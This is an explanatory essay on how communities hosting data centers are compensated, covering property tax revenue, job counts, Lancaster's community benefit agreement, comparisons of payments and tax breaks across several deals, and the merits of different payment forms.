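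American towns have long accepted host fees in return for taking landfills. Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan (2002), in *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills*, found that wealthier firms were more likely to pay higher fees, and that landfills taking risky waste paid more. They found only limited evidence that a community's racial makeup or income affected fees once they accounted for citizens' involvement. The findings suggest that organized residents get better terms, but they don't show how many landfills towns accepted because of the fees.

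A data center is more like a landfill than a nuclear repository, because its noise and water use are familiar and measurable. Payment is therefore more likely to win residents' agreement than it is for a repository, especially if they can refuse and the money is spent on things connected to the harm.

### What data centers pay in taxes

Property tax is the largest payment most host communities receive. Loudoun County, Virginia, expected about $895 million from data centers in fiscal 2025, according to WTOP's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*. That is roughly $2,000 per resident. Columbia Gorge News reported that data centers provide 38% of the county's general fund and that the property tax rate fell from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025.

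On a $700,000 house, the lower rate saves $2,380 a year. Not all of the saving comes from data centers, because counties often cut rates when house prices rise. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill was due to rise by about $141 in 2026 even though the rate stayed the same.

Loudoun now worries about depending on data center taxes. Data centers account for 45% of local taxes in its fiscal 2027 budget and 69% of the increase, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). If their payments fell by a fifth, the county would lose 9% of its local taxes. This could happen without any data center closing, because the county taxes servers at $4.15 per $100 of value and servers lose value quickly. The county has set up a stabilization fund for this risk, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents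 proposed budget for FY 2026*.

Few places can expect to do as well as Loudoun, and many towns give up much of the tax revenue to attract their first data center.

### Jobs after construction

Data centers create many more jobs while being built than afterward. A $6 billion project in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, should employ 600 skilled workers during construction and at most 175 people once it is running, according to ENR. That is about $34 million of investment for each permanent job.

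Some cities give large tax breaks for a small number of data center jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. In El Paso, Texas, the first phase of a project gets tax breaks worth about $110 million and must provide 50 jobs. If jobs were the only benefit, each would cost the public about $2.2 million. El Paso can reduce the tax break if the developer misses its target, whereas the figures for Marysville, Ohio, are only good-faith estimates.

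### The Lancaster agreement, clause by clause

In November 2025, Lancaster's city council approved a community benefit agreement for three data center buildings on two campuses. It was the only data center agreement the Federation of American Scientists found that was both fully executed and publicly posted, according to the group's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. The terms below come from the draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025).

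| Subject | Terms | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10 million to a community foundation and $10 million to a city clean energy fund | All of it depends on the two buildings on the east campus |
| Timing | $2.5 million to each fund when a building gets its construction loan, and again when it opens | Apart from $250,000 for planning, nothing is due until the owner has final permits and starts building |
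| Duration | 20 years | An owner that can't get its permits may end it |
| Water | 20,000 gallons a day of city water per campus | Does not cover water used at power plants |
| Noise | No louder than the surroundings before construction | After a complaint, the city can demand a new test only once every two years |
| Electricity | All from clean sources | Owners may buy renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the country |
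| Jobs | "Good faith efforts" to hire locally | No minimum number |
| Signatories | The city and three property companies | Residents cannot enforce it |

The financial terms are fairly secure. The owners must provide a $20 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if they don't, or a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. If an owner misses a payment and still hasn't paid within ten business days, the city can draw on the security. For other violations, the owner usually has 30 to 60 days to fix the problem before the city can go to court. A court could order a data center to stop operating, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*.

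The sum is modest, however. Lancaster has about 58,000 people, so $20 million over 20 years comes to roughly $17 per person per year. The city also collects its normal taxes, since it gave the developer no tax breaks. The cap on water use may matter more to some residents than the cash. The site's previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day.

The clean energy clause is weaker than it looks. An owner can satisfy it for all 20 years by showing a ten-year contract for clean power before opening. If the contract covers only 80% of the power, the owner can satisfy the clause by also making a single payment of $2.5 million or $5 million, depending on the campus. A certificate from a wind farm in another state may not reduce exhaust from the plants that supply Lancaster.

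Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) criticizes several other gaps in the agreement. The noise limit applies to each campus separately, so both could comply while their combined noise exceeds it. The agreement doesn't state how much power the buildings will use. The six-person committee that allocates the foundation's money has two seats for the owners but none reserved for residents.

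Lancaster had little power to refuse the data centers when it bargained with their owners. Its zoning officer had already advised in February 2025 that the city's rules allowed them, and the owners had bought the land and begun demolition. The city agreed to exempt the project from its planned zoning rules for data centers, as long as the owners submitted plans for the west campus within two years. It got enforceable limits on noise and water, which was a reasonable result given its position.

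The agreement did not win over everyone. Local business groups backed it in a letter from the Lancaster Chamber (2025), but the community group Lancaster Stands Up said it had received a version of the text only two days before the vote, according to Columbia Law School. LancasterOnline's *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement* (2025) reports that the council approved the agreement even though residents had asked for a delay or a rejection.

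Residents could have more control if they signed an agreement themselves. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* distinguishes public agreements, which a local government negotiates, from private ones between a developer and a coalition of residents, unions or other groups. A city can bargain with its zoning powers, but a coalition that signs its own contract can enforce it. A coalition could also include people outside the city limits, though a developer would need a reason to bargain with them.

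### Payments and tax breaks in other deals

A payment to a town may be much smaller than the tax break in the same deal. The table lists terms from five of the agreements the Federation of American Scientists reviewed.

| Place | Payment by the developer | Local tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None |
| St. Louis, Missouri | $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in all | None |
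| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None in the agreement |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | 75% to 100% of equipment tax for 25 years |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | About $529 million over 20 years |

In Cedar Rapids, the developer pays about 3 cents into the community fund for each dollar of its tax rebate. The city may still gain from the deal, because it expects up to $1 billion in property taxes before the rebate and might have received none otherwise. But the developer's $18 million contribution is more like a small reduction in its rebate than compensation. Residents of many places can't make this comparison, because only 11 of the 36 states with data center subsidies disclose which companies receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit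 Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*.

Some terms benefit the people most affected. Festus lets owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site sell them through a buyout program. Frederick County's developer accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, although the zoning allowed 70. In its *General Guidance*, New Jersey's economic development agency (NJEDA) encourages towns to make developers pay for any extra fire protection their projects require.

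Tying payments to a project's potential harms also reduces a legal risk. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that anti-bribery laws make it hard for local governments to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for an approval, but that officials can make binding agreements about those harms. This may be why Lancaster's agreement states that it is unconnected to the project's permits.

Companies have also made general promises. In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of serving its data centers, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. The figures from Cedar Rapids suggest that the tax promise could be worth more to a town than a community fund. But a town can't enforce a promise made only in a press statement. Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center told Spotlight PA that developers' informal contributions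 aren't always legally enforceable, so a town that relies on one should get it written into a contract.

### Who gets the money and who bears the harm

Local governments collect taxes from the data centers they host, but the pollution and electricity costs also reach people outside their borders. Montgomery County, Maryland, bears more of the estimated health cost of backup generators at Virginia's data centers than Loudoun County does, and gets none of Loudoun's $895 million in tax revenue. People in New Jersey may pay higher electricity bills because of the same data centers. In Southaven, Mississippi, the local government can tax the turbines, but most people in the nitrogen dioxide hotspot live in Tennessee.

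Payments to a host county can also fail to reach the residents most affected by the data center. A property tax cut helps a homeowner ten miles away as much as one next door with a similar house. Renters may get nothing unless their landlords pass on the savings.

Compensation can also miss the people harmed because residents move. O'Hare and Sanderson (1977), in *Fair Compensation and the Boomtown Problem*, studied aid to towns that grew suddenly because of nearby development. They concluded that the aid usually rewarded people who weren't harmed and missed many who were, because its designers confused a community with the people who lived there at a particular time. Someone who sells a house at a loss during construction never benefits from the later tax revenue, while the buyer gets a cheaper house and better-funded schools.

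A developer could avoid this by paying the people who owned or rented homes near the site on a fixed date. That would also remove any reason to move closer in order to qualify.

Distant opponents are harder to win over with money. O'Hare and colleagues doubted that it would persuade environmental groups, because leaders who accepted it would seem to be selling a principle. Replacing what a project damages can work better. In Wyoming, a dam company dealt with opposition by buying enough water rights to keep the river flowing to a whooping crane refuge downstream. Similarly, cleaner turbines might satisfy people in south Memphis more than a check would.

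### Forms of payment compared

The form of a payment affects both who receives it and whether the company has a reason to reduce the harm.

| Form | Whom it reaches | Incentive for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | People or governments that are party to the deal | None to reduce harm once it has paid |
| Yearly payment | Whoever lives there or governs each year | To keep its promises, if the payment rises when it breaks them |
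| Bill credit | Customers of a utility, including some outside the host county | None to reduce exhaust or noise |
| Regional fund | Every place that the fund's rules include | None, unless contributions depend on the harm |
| Charge per unit of damage | Whoever the law assigns the revenue to | To reduce harm whenever that costs less than the charge |

A lump sum suits a one-time loss, such as a fall in the value of a house. It is risky for a harm that may grow, because the town can't easily ask for more when the company adds generators. A yearly payment lets each generation of residents share the money, but it can make a town dependent on a company that may leave.

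A bill credit is the simplest way to reach households across a utility's territory, although a good large-load tariff would prevent some of the cost. The credit should be a fixed amount per household, because a discount on each kilowatt-hour would encourage people to use more power when supply is already short.

A regional fund can share tax revenue across county lines. Since the 1970s, the counties around Minneapolis and St. Paul have pooled 40% of the growth in their commercial and industrial tax base and shared it by formula. If Virginia shared 40% of Loudoun's data center revenue in a similar way, about $358 million a year would go into the pool. Loudoun would keep less of the revenue from data centers, so it might refuse more of them. That would be fair if it had been accepting projects mainly because other places bore the harm.

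Only a charge based on actual harm automatically rewards a company for polluting less. Suppose a data center causes $25 million of harm a year in the downwind county, and equipment costing $10 million a year would cut the harm to $10 million. If the company pays the county a fixed $25 million, it has no reason to buy the equipment. If it pays for the actual harm, it can spend $10 million on equipment and $10 million on the charge, saving $5 million. The payment covers the county's loss either way, but fewer people get sick under the charge.

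Setting the charge requires an estimate of the damage, and estimates for the Southaven turbines varied more than fivefold. Even an accurate charge might not have led SpaceXAI to install better pollution controls for a one-year stay, because the controls take years to pay off. The charge would also have to apply at the turbines' later sites.

The revenue also has to reach the people who are harmed. Tennessee's share of the estimated Southaven damage is about $17 million a year. Mississippi could charge the company for all the damage, but it would not have to send Tennessee its share unless Congress required it or the two states agreed to it.
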